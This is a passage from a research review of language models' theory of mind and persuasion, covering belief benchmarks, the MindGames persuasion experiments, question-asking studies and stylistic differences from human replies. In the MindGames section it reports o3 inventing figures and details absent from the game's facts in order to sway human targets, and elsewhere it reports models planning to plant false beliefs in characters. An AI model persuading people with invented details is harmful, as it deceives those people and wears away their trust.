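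In single attempts at the hard tasks, seven models including GPT-5.4 answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average but completed only about 5% of the tasks. No model completed any task in all three attempts, but comparing that result with the 45.0% exaggerates the gap, because that measure requires three successes instead of one.

There was no such gap on the standard tasks, however. The four models with complete results finished 27.9% of these tasks on average and answered 26.7% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues produced both sets by showing a task-writing program example tasks, most of which models had failed. The share of failed examples was higher for the hard set. As expected, the models completed fewer of the hard tasks, but they did much better on the hard set's belief questions. The gap therefore depends partly on how difficult the tasks and the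 belief questions are.

To address the common-sense objection, Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could complete it when they all had full information. This rules out failures caused by, say, not being able to open a fridge. They also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one. But keeping track of several partners with very few messages is also a planning problem, which completing the task with full information doesn't test.

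### Interpreting speech when the beliefs are given

What a speaker means can depend on what they know. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) gives the example "Can you open the window?" If the speaker doesn't know that the handle is broken, this is a request, and a listener who knows should say so. If both know it is broken, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the listener to take it as a real question about whether the window still opens.

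They built 200 short simulations of this kind, covering indirect requests, suggestions, refusals and threats as well as irony. In two of the five versions of each scene, the model was told what its character knew and what that character knew about the other person's knowledge. It then chose the listener's next action from four options. Accuracy was low throughout, and stating these beliefs outright made no clear difference.

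If this result holds more widely, correctly inferring a reader's beliefs would not be enough for a model to understand what the reader means. "It isn't about the money" means one thing from a person who has forgiven the debt and another from a person who is still waiting for an apology. But the simulation is weak evidence about current models. Lombardi and Lenci's abstract refers to GPT-4, but they ran the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, and they report no human answers. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, since two people who both know about a broken handle might still use the sentence as a request to try it.

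### Whether models consider mental states when nobody asks

A model replying to a forum post usually has to recognize that someone's state of mind matters without the cue that an explicit question would provide.

SimpleToM's applied questions are a partial test of this, since they don't mention what anyone knows. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. It discussed the danger of the snake at length but didn't consider that the neighbour had no way of knowing the snake was there. Across all the stories, a general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%. An instruction to think about what each person was aware of raised it to 87.4%, so the model could reason about awareness but often didn't without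 being told to.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test in which nine models described short, silent animations of two triangles in their own words. Psychologists developed the animations to see how readily people read intentions into movement. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other, and adults tend to describe the clips in those terms. The prompt asked the models what happens in the animation and did not mention thoughts or feelings.

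The models' descriptions of these clips averaged 2.31 on a 0-to-5 scale of how much intention they attributed to the triangles, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. The descriptions also fitted the clips less well (0.94 against 1.7, out of 3). All nine models scored below the adult average on both scales. They came closer to adults on clips in which one triangle simply chases or follows the other than on these, where a good description needs words like "tricks" or "persuades".

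The models may have struggled partly because they had trouble seeing what happened. They received each animation as a grid of 16 still frames rather than as video. When the researchers reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the average scores hardly changed, which suggests that those models weren't following the sequence of events, and a trick is hard to recognise without doing that. The test also included only four clips of this kind. Language models scored the new descriptions, whereas people had scored the adults'. The researchers checked the model judges against 14 reference descriptions but not against human ratings of the new descriptions.

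The triangles are therefore little evidence of how models reply to a written post. The family loans post describes the events in order, including the line about the weather, so a model doesn't have to reconstruct them from pictures. The snake story is closer to a written post, and it shows that a model can overlook what a person knows even when that is easy to work out from the text. But the model only had to choose between two actions in that story, whereas in a free reply it has to decide whether the person's state of mind is worth mentioning.

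## Finding out what a person thinks during a conversation

A persuader might find out what the family loans poster feels by asking a question, but won't by rereading the post. To ask a useful question, the persuader has to notice what they don't know and hold back their arguments until the poster answers.

### The MindGames task

Moore and colleagues use a game called MindGames to test planning theory of mind. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals, each of which may increase, decrease or have no effect on three attributes. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts about how the proposals affect the attributes, but the target knows only five.

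Each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for each change the player likes and loses one for each change they dislike, and the player prefers the proposal with the highest total. The researchers selected games in which the persuader wants one proposal, the target initially prefers another, and the target would choose the third if it knew everything. The persuader therefore fails if it says nothing or tells the target everything. To succeed, it has to disclose two particular facts and withhold two others.

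The game below takes its four missing facts from an example by Moore and colleagues. The other five facts are invented.

| | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | no effect | increase (target doesn't know) | no effect |
| Proposal B | no effect | increase (target doesn't know) | increase (target doesn't know) |
| Proposal C | decrease (target doesn't know) | increase | no effect |

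Suppose the target likes all three attributes, while the persuader likes safety, dislikes public trust and doesn't care about speed. The persuader then prefers A, which scores 0 for them while B and C each score −1. The target's totals change as it learns more:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
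| C also decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both missing facts about B as well | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C after the first disclosure because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The persuader should stop after the second disclosure.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win this game with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither. If the target disliked development speed, telling it that A increases speed would make A less attractive, so the persuader needs to ask what the target knows about the proposals and how it feels about the attributes before disclosing anything.

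A persuader who discloses facts at random will rarely win. For n random disclosures, with repeats allowed:

chance of winning = (7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) ÷ 9ⁿ

Here 7ⁿ is the number of sequences that avoid the two harmful facts, and the other terms remove sequences that lack one or both of the necessary facts. The chance is highest with six disclosures, at 7.5%. The researchers used a slightly higher baseline of 10% for their tests against a bot.

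### Persuading a rational bot

In the first experiment, the target is a program. GPT-4o classifies each message from the persuader as disclosing facts, asking what the target knows, or asking what it likes, and the program sends a scripted reply. The program answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. It accepts every fact it is given and always picks the proposal with the highest total, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

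The first results came from Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They recruited 124 people, who played about 200 games in each condition and won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did not significantly beat the 10% baseline in the hidden ones. (The paper's comparisons imply that it won 18% of them by one calculation and 10% by another.)

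In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues gave the task to o3, a newer reasoning model, and compared its results with those from the same human games. The model won 65% of the revealed games and only 6% of the hidden ones.

o3 lost even though it asked an average of 4.7 questions per hidden game about what the bot knew or liked, compared with 6.1 for people. They differed more in how many facts they disclosed, with o3 averaging 5.3 per hidden game and people 2.5. In revealed games, o3 asked 3.3 questions and disclosed 4.0 facts, while people asked 3.4 and disclosed 2.4. Both sensibly asked more questions when the bot's mind was hidden, but o3 also disclosed more facts in those games, when it had less idea which ones would help.

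It also matters whether a persuader asks questions before disclosing facts, because a disclosed fact can't be taken back. In one hidden game that Moore and colleagues print, o3 opened by praising its preferred proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about those attributes until its fourth message, and the bot answered that it disliked both. By the time the bot had revealed all its preferences, o3 had disclosed seven of the nine facts. It then argued that the proposal's effect on safety was a "10-point swing", although the game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and this didn't persuade the bot. A person who won a hidden game began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

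The 2025 data show the same pattern. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. No human had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

The human scores are low, and the average is misleading because some people never won and others won every game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble understanding the instructions. People also did no better when they could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, which is odd. The experiment shows that some people can find out what a target thinks and use it, but not that most people do this well.

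### Persuading people

The next two experiments used human targets. In the role-play experiment, the researchers assigned each target a set of preferences and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the other, targets used their own values. They first completed a survey on whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease, from which the researchers inferred their preferences. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

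The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal, along with the average number of questions and disclosures per game.

| Target's values | Target's mind | Human success | o3 success | Human questions / facts | o3 questions / facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Revealed | 35% | 66% | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
| Assigned | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 1.6 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 4.4 |
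| Own | Revealed | 54% | 94% | 1.3 / 1.8 | 1.1 / 4.9 |
| Own | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 1.3 / 2.6 | 0.6 / 5.1 |

In both experiments, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see what the target was thinking. When this was hidden, o3 still led, but not significantly. Moore and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their first version, from February 2026, that language models beat human persuaders "across all conditions", but they word the claim more cautiously in the current version.

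These samples are small because the researchers excluded many games. The role-play experiment had 152 participants and 413 games. Of these, 47 were unfinished and another 182 were excluded because the target's initial choice didn't fit the assigned preferences, leaving 184. The experiment with people's own values had 79 participants and 422 games. Of these, 52 were unfinished and another 224 were excluded because the target's initial choice didn't match the survey, leaving 146.

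The researchers also excluded games unevenly in the last experiment, dropping about half of the completed games with human persuaders but three-quarters of those with o3. They based the exclusions on a choice the target made before the conversation, so o3 can't have caused them. But the 94% success rate is 17 wins in 18 games, and since one person could play up to five games, those 18 may have involved only a few targets.

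With the excluded games put back, o3 still did significantly better in the revealed games, and its lead in the hidden games with people's own values became significant too, but its improvement from hidden to revealed games in that experiment was no longer significant. It is therefore fairly safe to say that o3 persuaded people at least as well as other people did, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

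To see whether the persuaders had disclosed the right facts, the researchers calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after each role-play conversation. In the hidden games, o3's disclosures and the human persuaders' disclosures would each have persuaded the bot 2% of the time, so both must have succeeded with people in some other way.

Part of the explanation is that people are more obliging than the bot. They volunteer what they want, and they may accept the persuader's proposal when it is as good for them as their own choice. The bot sticks with its earlier choice in that case. The people role-playing as targets never made a worse choice, by their assigned preferences, than the bot would have made, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

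Another part of the explanation may be that o3 embellished. The game's facts specify only whether an attribute goes up, goes down or stays the same. In a role-play game about school lunches, o3 told the target that a rival plan would cause "15-20 % food-waste". When a target in the last experiment asked how a proposal would help marine life, o3 described turbines that shelter fish and a fund for restoring kelp. The target later chose that proposal. Details like these can persuade a target even if o3 knows little about what the target thinks.

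Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by sharing a very large amount of information, but their own check on the role-play games gives this little support. Once they accounted for who was persuading, the number of different facts disclosed had no clear link to success, and longer messages were linked to less success.

### Whether o3 lacks a causal model of other minds

Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, which makes it possible to predict what a person would do if they learned a new fact. Associative theory of mind links observable cues to likely behaviour. A persuader relying on association might have learned that arguments about animal welfare often work on people who mention their pets, without knowing what this particular person believes.

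They argue that people have both kinds and that o3 probably relies on association. When the target's preferences are listed on the screen, a persuader can look for available facts that match them. In a hidden game, the persuader has to realise that the preferences are missing and find out what they are.

But o3's results in the revealed games are harder to dismiss as matching than this suggests. To win, o3 had to predict how each new fact would change the target's choice and withhold facts that would lead the target to choose the wrong proposal. It did this far more often than people did. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 is good at calculating which disclosures would change a target's choice but poor at finding out what the target thinks.

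They also concede that the results can't identify the mechanism. The model o3 may instead be weak at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what it has learned. The best evidence on this comes from variants of the hidden game in the 2025 study. o1-preview won 60% of the time when its prompt included a complete winning game as an example. It won 80% of the time, about as often as in the revealed condition, when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. The researchers ran only 20 games of each variant, but the improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

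o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but it rarely did so unprompted, and a hint that it might want to ask about preferences wasn't enough. Models without reasoning training also asked more in these variants but won no more often, so they seem to have had trouble using what they learned.

Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is part of having a model of another mind. This is reasonable, since a good doctor asks about symptoms even when no form requires it. But the finding then shows only what models do by default, not that they can't represent another mind. There are no comparable variants for o3.

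Another possible explanation is that the bot didn't volunteer information. Language models learn mostly from cooperative conversations, so o3 may have relied on the target to offer it. But human persuaders did better with the same bot, and even when o3 talked to people who did volunteer information, it didn't pick the facts that would have convinced the bot.

Errors by the message classifier are a less likely explanation. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater on disclosures 89.2% of the time and on questions 94.6% of the time. It missed 8 of 34 messages with disclosures and 3 of 17 with questions, enough to affect some games. But it also classified messages in the revealed games, most of which o3 won. Errors could explain the difference only if they mostly affected o3's questions, and the check doesn't separate errors by persuader.

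Published MindGames results seem to stop at o3, a model from April 2025. Evidence on newer models has to come from other tasks.

### Whether newer models ask, and what they ask

A good question is one whose answer the asker can't already predict. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, measured this in a version of the game Battleship. On each turn, a "captain" either asks a yes-or-no question about where the ships are or fires a shot. If the answers are always correct and p is the captain's estimate of the chance of a yes, then:

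expected information gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The gain from a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Someone replying to the family loans post could ask whether the van loan turned out badly, but if they are already 95% sure the answer is yes, the gain is only 0.29 bits. They would probably learn much more by asking whether the poster would lend to the sister if the brother repaid everything tomorrow, because the answer would help separate worry about money from hurt.

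Many of the models asked poor questions. Grand and colleagues found that 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's could not provide any new information. But GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average of 42 human players. This supports the view that a strong model can plan its questions when the rules offer asking as an option. The players were looking for ships, however, so the result may not extend to working out someone's motives.

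In ordinary use, models still seldom ask follow-up questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards direct answers. The study has no human baseline, and a person might also guess when a wrong guess would do little harm.

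Other work suggests that models are not simply reluctant to ask questions but judge poorly when to ask them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training a model to ask better questions raised the share of missing value it recovered from 27.7% to between 76% and 78% when it had to ask a set number. When it could choose how many to ask, it stopped too early. But *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a shopping conversation in which GPT-5.2 asked a simulated customer 20 questions, including several about whether the customer really didn't want pockets. It asked eight of the 20 before looking at the catalogue.

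Asking people directly can't reveal preferences they haven't formed yet. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested how well models satisfy the preferences of simulated shoppers and travellers. The best models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, usually completed the task but satisfied every preference in under 30% of cases. The hardest preferences were those that a user forms only after seeing new information. Someone on ChangeMyView may similarly have no view on whether a loan could be secured against the landlord's deposit until somebody suggests it.

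These studies all involve helping a user, who normally wants the assistant to understand. Models sometimes also ask many questions when they are trying to persuade someone. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that in conversations about opinions, the models' most common tactic was a probing question such as "What are your thoughts on ...?" Among participants who eventually changed their opinion, these questions succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 50% for logical arguments. A model could ask anyone a question this general, so asking it is weak evidence that the model has identified a gap in what it knows about the person.

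It's also unclear how much a persuader gains by asking questions. In a large trial reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders who relied mainly on open questions and listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The same was true of those who relied mainly on stories or on the other person's values.

### Planning what others will believe

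MindGames tests whether a persuader can find out what someone thinks and then act on it. Slater and colleagues tested only the second step, using their version of the Sally-Anne scene. A typical goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals combine several beliefs, including beliefs about what another character believes.

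On the tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and people 54.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47.5%), Claude Opus 4.1 (36.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (33.6%) succeeded less often than people. GPT-5 did about as well at bringing about the beliefs as it did at answering questions about a finished story, where it scored 76.8%. The other three models did much better on the questions, with Sonnet answering them correctly for 80.7% of the tasks.

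This is good evidence that a model newer than o3 can plan changes to what others believe. But nothing about the characters' minds is hidden from the planner. They believe what they see and go wherever they are sent, so the task is closer to MindGames' revealed condition, in which o3 also beat people. The interface may also have affected people's scores. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the researchers let them drag characters and objects around a screen. People's results also varied less than GPT-5's when the same tasks were moved to a different setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding.

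Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, studied a more familiar kind of influence, in which one person tries to support another without upsetting the rest of the group. Each of their 1,200 stories follows four people through five connected scenes. They describe models as generating dialogue but score them on multiple-choice questions. These cover what the supportive character should say next, how a remark will change what people think and feel, why it works, and which plan for all five scenes would lead to the desired result.

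Five graduate students averaged 76.6%, and GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 48.9%. Most of the difference came from the questions about how minds would change, on which GPT-4o scored between 33.1% and 41.2% and the students scored between 75.1% and 79.2%. On choosing what to say, GPT-4o scored between 62.4% and 76.8%, depending on the mental state involved, and beat the students on one of the four states.

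SimpleToM found almost the reverse. The models it tested could identify what someone believed but couldn't predict what that person would do. Here GPT-4o could often pick a suitable remark but couldn't work out its effect. This fits the associative reading, since a model trained on many kind and tactful remarks can recognise another without inferring its effects.

However, the questions about change are also longer and more complicated, because they involve several people and sometimes beliefs about beliefs. Language models wrote the stories, and the correct answers come from the mental states those models assigned to the characters, so a reasonable prediction could count as wrong. All the models tested were from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, so these results are weaker evidence about current models than the results for GPT-5.

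## How model replies differ from human replies in emotion, style and variety

Readers see only a model's reply, not what the model inferred about the poster. Model replies differ from human ones in tone, wording and choice of argument. Some of these differences may come from a house style, a way of writing that a model learns in training and uses with everyone, and others may come from what the prompt asked for, so a difference does not necessarily mean that the model misread the person.

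Researchers can partly separate these explanations. If a feature stays the same whatever the post says, the model isn't using it to respond to the reader. If the feature appears only after the model is trained as an assistant, that training probably caused it. If rewording the prompt removes the feature, the model was already able to write without it.

### Emotion

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave about 23,000 Reddit and Twitter texts on climate change to Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the reply task, each model received the text with no instructions. In the continuation task, the researchers prompted it to assume it was the author and expand the passage. A classifier then labelled every text as angry, disgusted, fearful, sad, joyful, surprised or neutral.

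All four models drifted towards neutral, especially in replies. More than half of Gemma's replies were neutral, whichever emotion the Reddit comment expressed. Its continuations kept more of the original emotion, and 34% of angry comments and 38% of fearful ones had continuations with the same label. But only 40% of neutral comments had neutral continuations, and some calm texts had angry ones, so part of the apparent loss of emotion may be ordinary change from one label to another.

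The results on intensity are less reliable. Xu and colleagues report that most model texts expressed anger, fear, disgust and joy less intensely than the originals, but they also write that anger and fear increased in most cases. Their table comparing models with people lists the same seven rows of results for Reddit and Twitter under different emotions, so at least some of the labels must be wrong.

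The study also compares each reply with the text it answers rather than with a human reply to the same text, and people often answer angry posts calmly too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a fairer standard for continuations, comparing the stylistic difference between model and human text with the normal variation between two consecutive human passages. An equivalent test for emotion would check how often an angry person's next paragraph is also angry.

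The models did stay on topic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rated 480 of the outputs for how well they fitted the original in topic and logic, and most scores were high. A human reviewer agreed with its ratings 75% of the time. These scores don't rule out a change in emotion, because a text can keep all its claims and lose its tone. For example, the poster who wrote about family loans said, "It isn't about the money. I can manage without it." A model might rewrite this as "The financial impact is manageable and is not my primary concern," which makes the same claims but no longer sounds hurt.

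Similarity scores can easily miss such a change. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers, and 87% of the scores comparing the meaning of the originals and rewrites were above 0.95.

*AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared model replies with human replies, which Xu and colleagues did not do. For each of 13,498 ChangeMyView posts, it used the most and least upvoted direct replies and one reply each from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A classifier scored the human replies 0.18 higher for negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this difference may come from including the least upvoted replies in the human average. The difference fits the 2024 ChangeMyView study, in which anger and sadness appeared only on the list of emotions for human replies.

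Dönmez and colleagues also describe the model replies as more emotionally intense, based on software that scores individual words by their emotional associations. The models scored higher on anticipation (by 0.12) and trust (by 0.10). Words such as "potential" and "opportunities" raise the anticipation score, so a reply full of them can count as intense while expressing little emotion. This result can therefore be consistent with the drift towards neutral.

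The difference in tone may also depend on the task. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by people and by Claude 3 Opus on the same 56 claims, including one about whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. The task was to argue about a claim rather than reply to a stranger who had just vented, and the average sentiment was almost identical, at 0.98 for people and 1.00 for Claude, where 0 is neutral.

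Gemma kept more emotion when the prompt made it the author of the text than when the text was presented as a user's message to an assistant. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that models' language also changes when the prompt asks for emotional instead of rational persuasion. A calm reply is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the poster's anger. To test whether a model adapts its tone to the person it is replying to, researchers could give it angry and calm versions of a post that make the same argument and compare the replies.

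### Reading difficulty, vocabulary and grammar

Carrasco-Farré measured reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Claude's arguments averaged 13.26 and people's averaged 12.16, a difference that about three extra words per sentence would produce. Claude also used a more varied vocabulary and more moral terms, 12.09 per argument compared with 9.91 for people. "Suffering" and "dignity" were much more common in Claude's arguments, while "love" and "bullying" were much more common in people's.

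These tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. Claude wrote four arguments for each of the 56 claims, or 224 in all, but the analysis has 672 entries, exactly three times as many. Every word count in the paper is also a multiple of three. Carrasco-Farré seems to have counted each argument once for every person who read it. Correcting this would not change the averages, and the differences in reading grade and overall moral language are large enough to remain statistically significant. Some smaller differences, such as Claude's more frequent appeals to care, probably would not.

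The difference in reading grade between Claude and humans disappeared when the prompt asked Claude to write as an expert in persuasion, but Claude used more moral language than humans with all four prompts.

The writing of newer models varies widely in how hard it is to read. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared reviews of research papers written by 12 models with reviews written by humans. The human reviews had a reading grade of 13.1, while Claude Haiku 4.5's had 13.7 and Llama-3.3-70B's had 25.4.

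Studies more consistently find that models use a narrower vocabulary than people. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. On ChangeMyView, Dönmez and colleagues found that this ratio was 0.20 higher in human replies. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it can make short human comments look more varied than they are. But human replies still scored 0.11 higher on a measure designed to depend less on length. For the paper reviews, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the shortest text of any model but still had the lowest ratio, 0.57 compared with 0.73 for people. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that people use a wider range of words and phrases.

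*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence about where the models' style comes from, comparing models before and after their training as assistants. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, which ranged from podcasts to academic papers. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the result with the second human passage on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

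GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as people. It used nominalizations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Llama 3 also wrote dense, noun-heavy prose after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The untuned versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. Larger models wrote no more like people than smaller ones did.

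This is strong evidence for a house style, since the models were given a sample of the right style and told to match it. It isn't quite conclusive, because untuned models continue text by default, whereas tuned models are trained to respond to requests. But the same habits appear in other tasks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that were supposed to make only minimal edits to essays cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised essays, they usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

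Model replies use fewer pronouns partly because models have no personal experiences to describe. Someone answering the post about family loans might write, "My sister and I didn't speak for a year over a car." A model would have to make this up. Its impersonal reply may be less engaging, but that doesn't mean it misunderstood the poster.

A model can also depart from its usual style when it has enough material to imitate. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model system ten years of one researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden partners and tried to pick out the researcher. They chose the system over a human friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show whether the system or the friends imitated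 the researcher better. It suggests that a current model can sound like a particular person, whereas GPT-4o couldn't match a style from one 500-word passage.

### How model replies argue on ChangeMyView

In *I understand your perspective*, first published in 2025, Dönmez and Falenska compared replies from the same three models with 7,254 human comments that had won a delta. They used classifiers to detect nine social purposes in each text, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing trust in the other person.

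Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Among the human comments that won deltas, trust was the second rarest of the nine purposes. Delta-winning comments were more likely than other human comments to share knowledge or point out something the commenter had in common with the poster. The models shared knowledge 47% less often than the delta winners and pointed out similarities 39% less often.

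Expressing trust is clearly part of the models' default style. If almost every reply does it, the trust can't depend much on who the poster is, even when the reply claims to understand that person.

Other features of the models' replies did vary with the post. GPT-3.5 matched a post's use of support, knowledge or similarity more often than the delta winners did. Dönmez and colleagues found that clear posts tended to get clear replies, with a correlation of 0.69 for the models and 0.44 for people. The models were therefore responding to how each post was written, which is different from responding to the poster. For example, a person who is hurt but writes about banks without emotion would get a clear, unemotional reply about banks.

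Dönmez and colleagues also scored the replies with classifiers for argument quality. The models scored higher than humans on impact (by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale), effectiveness and explicit respect. Their lead on impact and effectiveness is partly due to how they were selected, because Dönmez and Falenska had chosen them from a group of seven with the help of classifiers for those two qualities. Llama 3 scored much lower and was left out.

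People referred to others in the discussion much more than the models did (by 0.35) and asked for a justification more often (by 0.13). The setup could explain both results. The models saw only the original post, while human commenters could also read the other replies. The prompt ended with "You have one chance to change my view", which may have discouraged questions.

A classifier using all of Dönmez and colleagues' features told human and model replies apart with 99% accuracy. A similar classifier was 88% accurate on another set of ChangeMyView replies, in which models continued from the first 30 words of a human reply. The model replies in the second set came from 27 models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the lower accuracy suggests that some of the difference between human and model replies depends on how the reply begins.

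These differences didn't put readers off. Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a GPT-3.5 reply and a human comment that had won a delta for changing the poster's view. In 83% of cases, the majority thought the GPT-3.5 reply was more likely to change the poster's view, though nobody knows whether it would have. The preference was about the same whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge, so the model's sympathetic tone probably doesn't fully explain it.

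Models can also adapt to a reader in an unhelpful way. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 models with pairs of prompts that differed in the recipient's gender. All 13 changed their persuasive language in ways that matched gender stereotypes. Their style was therefore not completely fixed, but they adjusted it to the recipient's gender rather than to anything the person had said.

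### Variety across replies and across models

A single reply can be good and still be the one that every model gives. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, turned every response into an embedding, and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs. For n responses:

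average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

Among 50 responses from the same model, the average similarity between pairs was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with settings that make a model's word choices fairly random. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main groups on Jiang and colleagues' plot, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

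To show how high these scores are, they compared them with scores for responses to different requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

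Some repetition remains after this correction. In the original data, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase diversity, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses they obtained from the original project and the weaver in only 3.3%, so one idea was dominant and many others were rare. If anything, this is more concentrated than the two clusters originally described.

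Neither study has a human baseline. The river is a very old metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. *We're Different, We're the Same*, the study of creative prompts, found more variety among people than among models, but it didn't cover arguments.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments people and models make, using 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates on questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, its judgments matched those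 of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

An argument counts as unique if nobody else in its group made it. Larger groups contain more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the chance that an argument would have no match in a random sample of m arguments:

chance of no match = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number that overlap with this one, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If nine people each wrote an essay and one of the other eight made the same argument as this one, the chance that this argument is unique in a sample of five that includes it is 35 ÷ 70, or 0.5. The unique rate is the average of these chances.

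| Who wrote the essays | Unique main arguments (%) | Unique supporting arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.3 | 41.0 |
| Models, given only the question | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Models, asked for diverse essays | 45 to 82, depending on the model | 22.9 |
| Models, given a writer's position, background and tone | not applicable | 18.4 |

The supporting arguments come from 16 debates in which several people and all five models defended the same main argument.

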